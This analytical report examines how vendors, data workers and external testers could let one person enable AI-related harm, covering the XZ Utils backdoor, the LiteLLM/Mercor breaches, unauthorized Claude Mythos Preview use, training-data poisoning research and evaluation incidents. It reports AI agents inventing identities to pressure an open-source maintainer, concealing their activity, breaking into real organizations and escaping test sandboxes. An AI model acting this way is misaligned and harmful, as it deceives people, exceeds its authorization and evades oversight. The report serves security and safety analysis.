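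Several facts that matter for an authority map remain unconfirmed. Fireworks has not explained how the attacker first got its internal credentials. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that the credentials used against Uber belonged to an employee of the vendor, but Fireworks' bulletin, as other outlets quote it, describes them only as "internal". If they were one employee's login, an attacker could perhaps have got the same result by manipulating that employee. The concern would instead be anyone who can read an automated system's secrets if the credentials belonged to such a system. Fireworks' spokesperson did not address Whittaker's questions about the incident, according to *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach*. David also points out that none of the public statements confirm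 that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses.

Fireworks attributes the attack to a financially motivated group that resells stolen access to AI models. Nobody has reported that an employee helped, willingly or under pressure. The incident therefore provides evidence about what an attacker can access with a vendor's credentials, but little about how easily someone could recruit a vendor's staff.

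Fireworks was one of many platforms affected. The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that reported incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame a single group. In two cases it followed closely, someone tested the stolen keys within 30 minutes of getting them. Thieves made more than a million successful requests in 13 hours with one key, even though its use was restricted. Fireworks told Uber about the breach three days after discovering it and two days after Uber's data was stolen. A customer that waits for its vendor's warning before replacing a key will often replace it only after thieves have used it.

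The damage from a breach at a vendor depends largely on what the customer gave the vendor. In November 2025, attackers broke into Mixpanel, which analyzed traffic on OpenAI's website for programmers, and took limited information about customers. OpenAI reported that no passwords, keys or conversations were exposed. Braintrust, by contrast, stored its customers' keys to AI models, which an attacker could use to get into other companies' systems. After a breach in May 2026, it had to ask customers to replace those keys. A security executive told SecurityWeek that the damage could extend to "every downstream customer's AI stack".

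### Open-source maintainers as targets of persuasion

An attacker can gain control of a software project without stealing a credential, by persuading its maintainer to share control. This happened to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it alone and unpaid for years. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful contributions. In 2022, other accounts, which many investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and urged him to hand over some of the work. Collin had written publicly that he was unwell and that XZ was a hobby project. By 2023, Jia Tan could publish releases.

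In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, with a backdoor that would have let its creator run commands on affected machines through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but few of the stable versions that most servers run. The person or group behind the name Jia Tan has not been identified.

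Collin's case also shows that adding a second maintainer can make a project less safe. If a release needs both maintainers' approval, an attacker has to win over both. If either can publish alone, as in XZ Utils, the attacker can target either one or, as happened here, become one of the two maintainers. In a fault tree, the first arrangement is an AND gate and the second is an OR gate, but a public list of maintainers doesn't show which arrangement a project uses.

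The campaign against Collin took more than two years of human work. In July 2026, an AI agent attempted something similar in days, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks, using seven models. To measure what the models could do, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

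In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to solve its challenge by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer into accepting its change. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI noticed the activity on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

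The conditions make it hard to say how often this would happen elsewhere. Errors in some task instructions led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution, although agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents to stay away from real people. The 10 runs were also not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. Dassanayake and colleagues had listed cooperation between copies of a model as one skill a manipulation attack might need, and these agents did a simple version of this through a public website.

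AISI is also uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. This uncertainty matters for a safety case that relies on the model being unwilling to deceive anyone, because a model that thinks it is in a game may behave differently outside one. What the model believed would have mattered much less to the project's users if the maintainer had accepted the code.

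The refusal is welcome, but it is weak evidence that maintainers in general would resist. If half of all maintainers gave in to such an approach, a single attempt would still fail half the time. An agent can make many attempts. Suppose a developer's software depends on 300 independent maintainers, each able to publish a release alone, and an agent has a 1% chance of persuading each one. It would have about a 95% chance of persuading at least one. This assumes the agent can approach all 300 before anyone warns the others, but a public campaign would probably attract attention sooner.

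AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that after the disclosure security specialists warned about approval processes that depend on one person's judgment. A project can remove that dependence by requiring a second maintainer to approve every release. But many small projects have only one maintainer, and XZ Utils shows why they should be careful about how they add another.

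### What signatures and software inventories establish

Suppliers can give a developer several kinds of technical evidence about their products. Each kind helps the developer identify the product it has received or detect changes to it. The developer can learn much less from this evidence about the people behind a release.

| Method | What the developer learns | What one person at the supplier might still do |
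|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program | Which components and versions it has received | Put harmful code into a listed component |
| Signed build | Someone with the supplier's key signed this file, and nobody has changed it since | Sign a harmful file, if one person can use the key |
| Reproducible build, which independent parties can recreate exactly | The finished program matches the published source code | Put harmful code into the source |
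| Firmware attestation | The device reports firmware with an expected fingerprint | Release harmful firmware and have the supplier list its fingerprint as genuine |

A software bill of materials is the most useful of these for drawing the map, because it lists projects whose maintainers the developer may have overlooked. When the XZ Utils backdoor became public, an organization with complete inventories could quickly look up which of its machines had the affected versions. But an inventory doesn't identify the people who can publish each component, and it generally leaves out services that run elsewhere, so Fireworks would probably not have appeared in an inventory of Cursor's editor.

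A digital signature is reliable only if outsiders can't obtain the key behind it. Hackaday describes an extreme failure at eMudhra, an Indian company that issues the digital certificates computers use to recognize websites and software publishers. In October 2026, researchers found that eight of its private keys, including two for certificates used in signing software, were tiny numbers, one of them 4. Anyone could have worked out the keys from public information since April 2025, so a valid signature that depended on one of those two software certificates could have come from almost anyone. Browser makers blocked the certificates within hours, but other software may continue to accept them for much longer.

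A genuine signature may offer no protection. SolarWinds signed the altered software with its own key, and Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases of XZ Utils. Attackers also got tampered versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models, to users through the project's normal distribution channel. In the Cursor attack, by contrast, the thief replaced another company's product. Each user's editor could have rejected the tampered copies if it had checked for a signature made with a key that only Anthropic held.

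A reproducible build would have been a better defense than a signature in the SolarWinds case, because the altered program would not have matched what other parties compiled from the same source code. To hide the change, an attacker would have to alter every party's build in the same way. Reproducible builds therefore take some power away from an individual build engineer, which makes them stronger evidence than signatures for the claim that no single person can cause a catastrophe. They don't protect against harmful source code, because every party would compile the same harmful program.

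That protection only partly covered XZ Utils. The attacker hid most of the harmful code in files that looked like test data. He or she added the instructions that activated it only to the packaged release, not to the public repository where people review changes. Anyone who rebuilt the program from the package would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Comparing the package with the repository would have revealed the extra instructions, but such packages routinely contained generated files that the repository lacked, so a difference was not suspicious in itself.

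Firmware attestation has a similar limit, because the list of approved fingerprints usually comes from the supplier. It can catch a technician who installs altered firmware in the data center, but if the supplier's own release is harmful, the fingerprint will still match.

To judge whether one of the supplier's employees could do the damage alone, the developer needs to know how many people must approve a release, whether the system enforces that number, and who can change the rule. The developer can learn part of this from some signing systems. For example, The Update Framework, an open design for distributing software securely, lets a project require signatures from several keys, and each customer's machine checks that enough of them are present. The customer then knows that a release was signed with, say, three keys, but still has to ask the supplier whether three different people held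 them.

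## Data vendors and contract workers

An engineer at a software supplier has to hide a harmful change from reviewers, but data workers are paid to change the model. They write examples of good answers, rank the model's answers, and draft the problems and scoring guides it trains on. Some try to make an unreleased model misbehave so that the developer can correct it. The developer usually pays a vendor, which recruits the workers. Other vendors supply help-desk staff, who may never use a model but can often reset the logins of people who do.

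### What data workers can reach

Someone who ranks a new model's answers needs access to it, often before its release and sometimes without the usual safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The filters were still missing in February 2026, when the company published its first Risk Report. Anthropic later wrote that this report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

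Most of the 133 million conversations were presumably routine, so the total is a poor measure of harm. But any of the contractors could have asked a dangerous question without a filter to stop it. An analyst who counted the filters as a safeguard against everyone would have overestimated how hard it would be for these workers to cause harm. Anthropic made this mistake in a document meant to assess catastrophic risk, so other developers may well have made it too.

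Data workers also read instructions that can show which weaknesses a developer is trying to fix and how it judges a good answer. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, one of the largest data vendors, kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI online, where anyone with the link could open them. The documents included manuals that Google had marked confidential. Scale turned off public sharing in response. A list of a vendor's workers and projects would also help an attacker choose whom to approach.

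### From a security scanner to Mercor

In spring 2026, a series of breaches may have helped outsiders use one of Anthropic's most restricted models. The breaches began when attackers compromised Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models, ran Trivy automatically as part of its release process.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), names three weaknesses that let the attackers continue from there. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a version it had checked. All the steps of its release process shared one environment. That environment held the credentials for publishing new versions, where Trivy could read them.

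On March 24, the attackers used those credentials to publish two harmful versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python libraries. The malicious code was not in LiteLLM's main source code, so a customer who reviewed that source code would have found nothing wrong.

NHS England Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) says the harmful versions of LiteLLM could steal secrets from a computer and give the attackers lasting access. Dholakia and Jaff write that PyPI blocked these versions after about 40 minutes, but the NHS alert gives times almost three hours apart, so a company checking whether it downloaded them should search the longer period. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the project released a clean version on March 30, using a new process with isolated environments.

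Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* gives a different explanation, tracing the LiteLLM breach to allegedly fake security certifications from Delve, a company that sold help with certification. A false certificate might have led customers to trust LiteLLM too much, but it would not have given anyone LiteLLM's publishing credentials. Dholakia and Jaff's account is more convincing because it explains how the attackers got those credentials.

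The victims included Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train and evaluate models for several leading developers. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), a service that tracks cyberattacks, called Mercor the first organization to confirm publicly that the campaign had breached it. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports that Mercor said it had contained the incident and hired outside investigators, but that its spokesperson did not immediately answer questions about the group's claims.

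Mercor's customers could not tell at first what they had lost. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether its training data had leaked, according to WIRED reporting cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. For these developers, LiteLLM was a fourth party and Trivy was one step further away. A developer that had identified everyone at Mercor would still have missed the people who could publish a new version of Trivy.

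### The unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two weeks after the attack on LiteLLM. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gave access to launch partners and about 40 other organizations so they could repair their own systems first, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

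A small group from a private online forum began using the model that same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (April 21, 2026), which relied on documents and one unnamed person. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* gives that person's account of how the group got in. One member had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for another company. The Mercor breach had revealed the format of the online addresses Anthropic used for earlier models, and the group used that format to guess Mythos's address.

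Anthropic confirmed to reporters only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that the company had so far found no compromise of its own systems. Some headlines called the incident a leak or a breach of Mythos, which could suggest that someone took the model itself.

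| Claim | Who made it | Support made public |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders used Mythos Preview from April 7 | The unnamed person | Screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg show use, though not necessarily the start date |
| They used a contractor's access and details from the Mercor breach | The unnamed person | The person's account; Anthropic confirmed only that the report concerned a vendor environment |
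| They could use other unreleased Anthropic models | The unnamed person | The person's account |
| They avoided cybersecurity tasks | The unnamed person | The person's account; Anthropic could check its logs |
| Anthropic's own systems were unaffected | Anthropic | The company's statement that it had found no evidence of this by late April |

Anthropic later confirmed a similar incident. The Next Web reports that the company investigated after an outside tip in April and found that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use its models. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, and the route stayed open for several weeks. This may be the incident Bloomberg reported, since the month, the model and the involvement of contractors all match. But Bloomberg's source described a guessed address and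 one contractor's existing permissions, so the two could be separate incidents.

If the source is right, an authority map might have listed the contractor's permission as "may evaluate these models", while the contractor could use any model whose address the group could guess. A Slashdot commenter concluded that Anthropic had controlled access through a general group of testers, without a separate permission for Mythos. The commenter had no inside knowledge, but this would explain the story. If the commenter was right, the secrecy of the address was a second safeguard. The Mercor breach helped remove it for everyone with the contractor's kind of access, without changing anyone's listed permissions.

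Nobody has reported that the group copied the model's weights. They sent requests to a model that ran on someone else's machines, so Anthropic could still monitor the requests and shut off access.

But some catastrophes require only the use of a model. An attacker who wants help breaking into a power company's network needs the model's answers, not its weights. Whether this contractor could have caused such a catastrophe alone depends on which safeguards applied to the account, and Anthropic has not published enough to settle that. The group reportedly kept to simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid being noticed. It still had access when Bloomberg published its story, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Monitoring that looks for dangerous requests may miss an unauthorized user who has not yet made one.

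Contractors were also a small part of the group with access to Mythos. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that a leak was bound to happen. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was how easy access had been in this case.

### Influence through training data

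Data workers can also affect models they never get to use. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more text, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest.

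The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a passage of normal text, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then random gibberish. They wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and otherwise behave normally. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. For the largest model, those were about 0.00016% of the training text.

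The study suggests that, at least for this kind of attack, the number of documents an attacker contributes matters more than their percentage of the training data. Many people had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would become harder as models grow. The result means that a developer can no longer assume one data worker contributes too little to pose a risk. Someone who wrote ten documents each workday would reach 250 in five weeks, and a simple program could generate them in seconds.

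The study still does not show that one contractor could cause a catastrophe. The behavior it tested, writing gibberish, is easy to teach and mostly a nuisance. The researchers left open whether the pattern continues for more complex behavior or for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, as leading models probably are. They also put the documents into the training data themselves. A contractor would have to get documents past the vendor's reviewers and the developer's filters, which might well catch pages of gibberish.

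The researchers' smaller experiments with fine-tuning are closer to what vendors' workers do. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The researchers tried to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, even when the total number of examples varied a hundredfold. Training a backdoored model on 50 to 100 examples of ignoring the trigger weakened the backdoor considerably, and 2,000 examples nearly eliminated it. But a developer can write such examples only if it knows or can guess the trigger.

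Workers who only rank answers seem to have less influence. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr found that an attacker had to corrupt about 5% of the rankings before a backdoor reliably survived into the finished model. If 1,000 people contribute equally, an attacker would need 50 of them, but in a specialist project with 20 equal contributors, each supplies 5%. Developers often need small groups of experts for the most sensitive subjects, such as biology, so an authority map should record each person's share of a project's data.

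A successful backdoor would usually be only one part of a cut set. Suppose a worker trains a model to answer questions about biological weapons whenever it sees a secret phrase. The attacker would still need considerable skill and materials, and would have to get past any filters that run separately from the model. Those filters would not stop a worker whose feedback platform runs the model without them.

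### Outsourced staff who took bribes or believed a caller

There is little public evidence about how easily someone could recruit an AI data worker. Two cases from other industries involve outsourced support staff, who also work for one company and have access to another's systems.

In May 2025, the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support agents overseas to copy customer records. The company told Maine's attorney general that the theft affected 69,461 people. The records, which the agents could already access for their work, included addresses, account balances and images of identity documents. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction, and estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million.

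Reuters reported that at least part of the breach took place at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, where an employee in India was seen photographing her work screen with her phone. More than 200 people at the site lost their jobs. TaskUs said it had identified two people who had accessed information illegally and believed they had been recruited as part of a wider criminal campaign.

Months before the disclosure, Coinbase's security monitoring had caught agents looking at records without a business reason, and the company had fired them. It recognized these cases as a single campaign only after the criminals demanded money. A developer could make the same mistake by treating each dishonest data worker as an isolated disciplinary problem.

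The agents could not take customers' money because they had no passwords or private keys. The criminals wanted the records so they could pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency. A theft required both bribing an agent and deceiving a customer, and the agent's records made the customer much easier to deceive. Multiplying the chance of bribing an agent by the usual chance of deceiving a customer would therefore have underestimated the risk.

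In the second case, a vendor's workers were allegedly tricked rather than bribed. Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, sued its outsourcing company Cognizant in July 2025 over a cyberattack two years earlier. Clorox alleges that a criminal called the help desk that Cognizant ran for it, pretended to be an employee and said he had no password. The agent allegedly gave him one without checking who he was. According to the complaint, agents also reset the additional login checks, and the caller used the same trick to take over the account of an employee who worked in security. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million.

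Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, that it had performed them reasonably, and that it had not managed Clorox's cybersecurity. It blamed the damage on Clorox's "inept internal cybersecurity system". Both companies could be partly right, because a careless reset can let an intruder in and weak internal defenses can let the intruder do far more harm.

If Clorox's account is accurate, this is a real example of the help-desk route described earlier. Clorox says its procedures required agents to verify callers. A map based on those procedures would have shown the check as a safeguard, even though an agent could skip it.

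According to Clorox, the agent meant no harm and believed the caller was a colleague. An AI system might find deceiving an agent easier than bribing one, since it would need no money and could call many agents until one skipped the check.

### Pay, turnover and subcontracting

Job turnover makes these workers harder for developers to track. In September 2025, WIRED reported that more than 200 GlobalLogic workers who rated and improved Google's AI products had lost their jobs in at least two rounds of cuts, which workers said came without warning. GlobalLogic paid some of its expert raters $28 to $32 an hour, while people hired through other contractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Google responded that the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those companies were responsible for their working conditions. This may be correct as employment law, but because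 some raters work for subcontractors, a list of GlobalLogic's employees would omit some of the people rating Google's models.

A vendor's workforce can also change quickly when its customers change. Scale AI laid off 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors in July 2025, a few weeks after Meta bought almost half of the company and some of its other customers began to leave.

A list of a vendor's workers can go out of date quickly. If a vendor replaces 5% of its workers each month and sends the developer a new list every three months, then by the time the next list arrives, about 14% of the names on the old one (1 − 0.95³) belong to people who have left, and the same number of newcomers are missing. Mapping jobs instead of names would not fully solve this, because freelancers often work through several platforms at once. One person could write training data through one vendor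 and test the resulting model through another.

A contract worker may also be using a false identity. In June 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that North Korean workers had used stolen or fake identities to get remote technology jobs at more than 100 American companies. Data vendors that recruit online and never meet their workers could have the same problem. A background check on a stolen identity would show only the record of the person it was stolen from.

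Low pay probably makes bribery cheaper. In 2023, TIME reported that Sama, a vendor that labeled harmful text for OpenAI, had paid workers in Kenya about $1.32 to $2 an hour. A lawsuit over the Coinbase theft alleges that criminals paid a TaskUs employee $200 per photograph of customer data, which would be 100 hours' wages for someone earning $2 an hour.

Better pay would not remove the risk. Mercor said in October 2025 that its specialists earned more than $85 an hour on average, and the person who spoke to Bloomberg described the Mythos users as curious about new models and did not mention money. It is also unclear whether the contractor who helped them still worked for the vendor. The Next Web describes someone currently employed there, while the passage Slashdot quotes says only that the person had done contract work for the company. If that work had ended, an up-to-date list of the vendor's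 staff would not have included the person whose access the group used.

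## External testers and red-teamers

Anthropic overlooked the missing filters on its contractors' feedback platforms, but developers often switch filters off deliberately for external testers. Before the public can use a new model, these testers try to find out what it can do and how it might fail. Red-teamers do this by acting as attackers. Most testers work for specialist companies, nonprofits, universities or government institutes. Some are individual contractors, like the one whose permissions reportedly helped a group of outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview.

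### What testers receive and why

A finished model may refuse questions about dangerous viruses, so a tester who wants to measure its knowledge needs a version that answers them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company by default gives testers models that are ready for the public, and gives them deeper access when a test requires it. Before GPT-5's release, for example, biology and cybersecurity testers tried the model with and without its safeguards. Other testers read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This can reveal sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly because it has detected a test.

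METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reports that OpenAI gave it the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims for its evaluation of the model (METR, 2026). For a review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, METR also drew on unredacted internal documents and interviews with key employees.

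Deeper access can help testers find problems in a product as well as in a model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), that access helped the center's team understand how the system was built. The team later found two flaws in the released product. At first the team thought the flaws were harmless, but it then built an attack by combining them with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time.

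| Access | Why a good test may need it | What one tester could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries to an unreleased model | To measure its abilities before release | Use the model early or let others use the account |
| A model without safeguards | To see abilities that filters and refusals hide | Get dangerous help that no customer can get |
| Raw chain of thought | To detect sandbagging or scheming | Copy reasoning that the developer keeps from the public |
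| Fine-tuning | To learn what an attacker could train the model to do | Train a copy of the model to stop refusing |
| Internal documents and interviews | To check the evidence behind a safety claim | Learn where the defenses are weakest |
| On-site work | To examine code and monitoring systems | Try to gain further access from inside the network |

Outsiders rarely do the most demanding fine-tuning tests. To find out how dangerous an attacker could make its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model itself and asked outside experts to review the method. It explained that few organizations other than major developers have the necessary equipment and expertise.

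Expert testers can be more dangerous than data workers with the same access, because a data worker who gets an unfiltered answer about biological weapons would usually lack the skill to use it. OpenAI has invited specialists, chosen for that skill, to try their own biological scenarios from start to finish on a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. They would still need materials, and the developer might notice what they were asking. But OpenAI also offers some testers zero data retention, so it keeps no copy of their exchanges. This presumably protects confidential test questions, but OpenAI then has no conversations to search. An authority map should therefore have a separate entry for anyone who has both an unfiltered model and an account without retention.

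The contract terms OpenAI has published deal mainly with secrecy. Testers sign nondisclosure agreements and need the company's written approval to publish. The excerpts require a testing firm to take all reasonably necessary steps to keep information confidential, but they don't list specific steps, such as background checks on the firm's staff.

### The Irregular incidents

In spring 2026, a mistake in the test setup of one firm, Irregular, affected four developers. Irregular had written the paper on confidential inference with Anthropic under the name Pattern Labs. It ran capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did, and some of them broke into real organizations.

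The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a separate test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. It found six runs, the earliest from April, in which its models had breached three organizations:

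- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful Python package on PyPI. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials from there to get further into that company's infrastructure.
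- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

OpenAI (2026) reported a case much like the first. Its model broke into a real website that shared the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Meta confirmed its case on August 5, after The Information reported it. In a statement quoted by CTV News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann), the original report, adds that the model changed the company's internal systems, according to an unnamed source.

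Google confirmed its three cases only on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* says that Gemini guessed a password in one case and used credentials from public online repositories in the others.

| Developer | Public disclosure in 2026 | Real organizations breached | Did the model stop, according to the developer? |
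|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 30 | Three | Only the research model, after it had broken in |
| OpenAI | August 4 | One website | Not stated |
| Meta | August 5 | One | Not stated |
| Google | September 18 | Three | Yes, in all three cases |

The last column is based on the developers' own statements. Adding up the organizations to get eight could count the same one more than once, because Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that models from different customers attacked the same real domain.

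### Where the accounts differ

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told the affected developers in late July, but Anthropic says it found the incidents itself on July 24 and told Irregular on July 27. OpenAI heard from Irregular two days later. These accounts are consistent if Anthropic's discovery led Irregular to check its other customers' tests. Constantin dates the breaches to May, which matches Google's account, but Anthropic's earliest incidents were in April.

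Irregular says that the issue came from a single test scenario and that the disclosures do not describe materially separate incidents. Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular's explanation fits the first incident well but does not account for the harmful package or the scan of 9,000 targets. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, pointing out that incidents with the same cause can still be separate.

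The companies also describe the cause differently. OpenAI and Meta call it a misconfiguration by Irregular or in its test environment. Anthropic also calls it a misconfiguration, but adds that there was a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", which makes Anthropic partly responsible. Irregular blames the matching name on a human oversight, says that the real domain was little known, and notes that new domains appear all the time. Woodward complained that these are three different explanations and that checking the names again before each test would address only one of them.

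Learning who was affected also took a long time. On August 7, Irregular declined to say whether other clients had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular published its findings later that month and said it had timed them to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google did not comment publicly for another month.

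ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it stayed silent because its safety measures had worked as intended. That explanation is only partly convincing. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real, but it had already entered their systems, and the network meant to keep it away from them had failed.

### One supplier's network and four developers' maps

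Nobody has reported that anyone bribed, threatened or deceived an Irregular engineer. A mistake was enough, because the developers had already removed other protection. Anthropic ran these tests without the filters and monitoring of its released models, and says they would have blocked what its models did. It relied on a closed network instead, and Irregular ran the network. An analyst could write the failure as:

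real organization breached = safeguards off AND network open AND model attacks what it finds

The safeguards were off by design. The instructions weakened the third barrier, since a model told it has no internet access has some reason to think every company it finds is simulated. Anyone who could open Irregular's network could therefore supply the missing condition for all four developers. This is a common cause, like the identity vendor whose administrator could log in as both approvers, except that it affected several companies.

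A map entry for Irregular should have recorded that someone there could connect a model without safeguards to the internet. This happened, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed for about three months. An entry such as "Irregular: may query unreleased models" would have left out that possibility.

The breaches were far from catastrophic, but an attacker could repeat the mistake deliberately with a more capable model. Irregular says that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, so a request to open a connection might not seem odd to an engineer. Engineers also have little time to question an unusual setting, because Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. The scenario with the matching name was meant to measure whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data.

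### Supplier management or model behavior?

Constantin argues that the incidents suggest a problem with how developers manage a supplier, because they all stemmed from one badly configured test environment. If four developers had separately lost control of four models, that would have suggested a problem with the models. Irregular likewise sees nothing notable in any particular model's behavior, and Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Several facts support these views. The models used a path that was already open, relied mostly on basic techniques, and were pursuing the goal they had been given.

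But the open network did not by itself determine how far a model went, since models behaved differently on it. Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from these three uncontrolled incidents, and they can't establish that newer models are generally safer.

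The AISI tests described earlier are further evidence that agents' behavior matters, because AISI had opened the internet on purpose and agents took actions there that it had not authorized. ComplexDiscovery distinguishes such overstepping from a sandbox escape, in which a model breaks through its containment, as OpenAI's models did before they reached Hugging Face. Better supplier management would help most with open networks and least with escapes.

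The risk from external testing also depends on developers' decisions. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta about its internal safeguards, including how it authorizes tests with reduced guardrails. Irregular could expose the outside world to an unprotected model only because someone at the developer had agreed to supply one.

An authority map needs the supplier reading because the developer uses it to find the person at Irregular who can open the network. The developer has to study the model to estimate how often an open network would lead to harm. Irregular says such cases occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. That rate is low for a single run, but even at half that rate, a developer should expect about five cases in 100,000 runs.

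### The pledges to embed evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. An evaluator who sees only a finished model can't tell whether a disturbing result was a fluke or came from how the company trained the model. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that commits them to independent outside assessment. The pledges and the accord are voluntary.

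Anthropic has gone further in carrying out its pledge. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticize publicly without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk.

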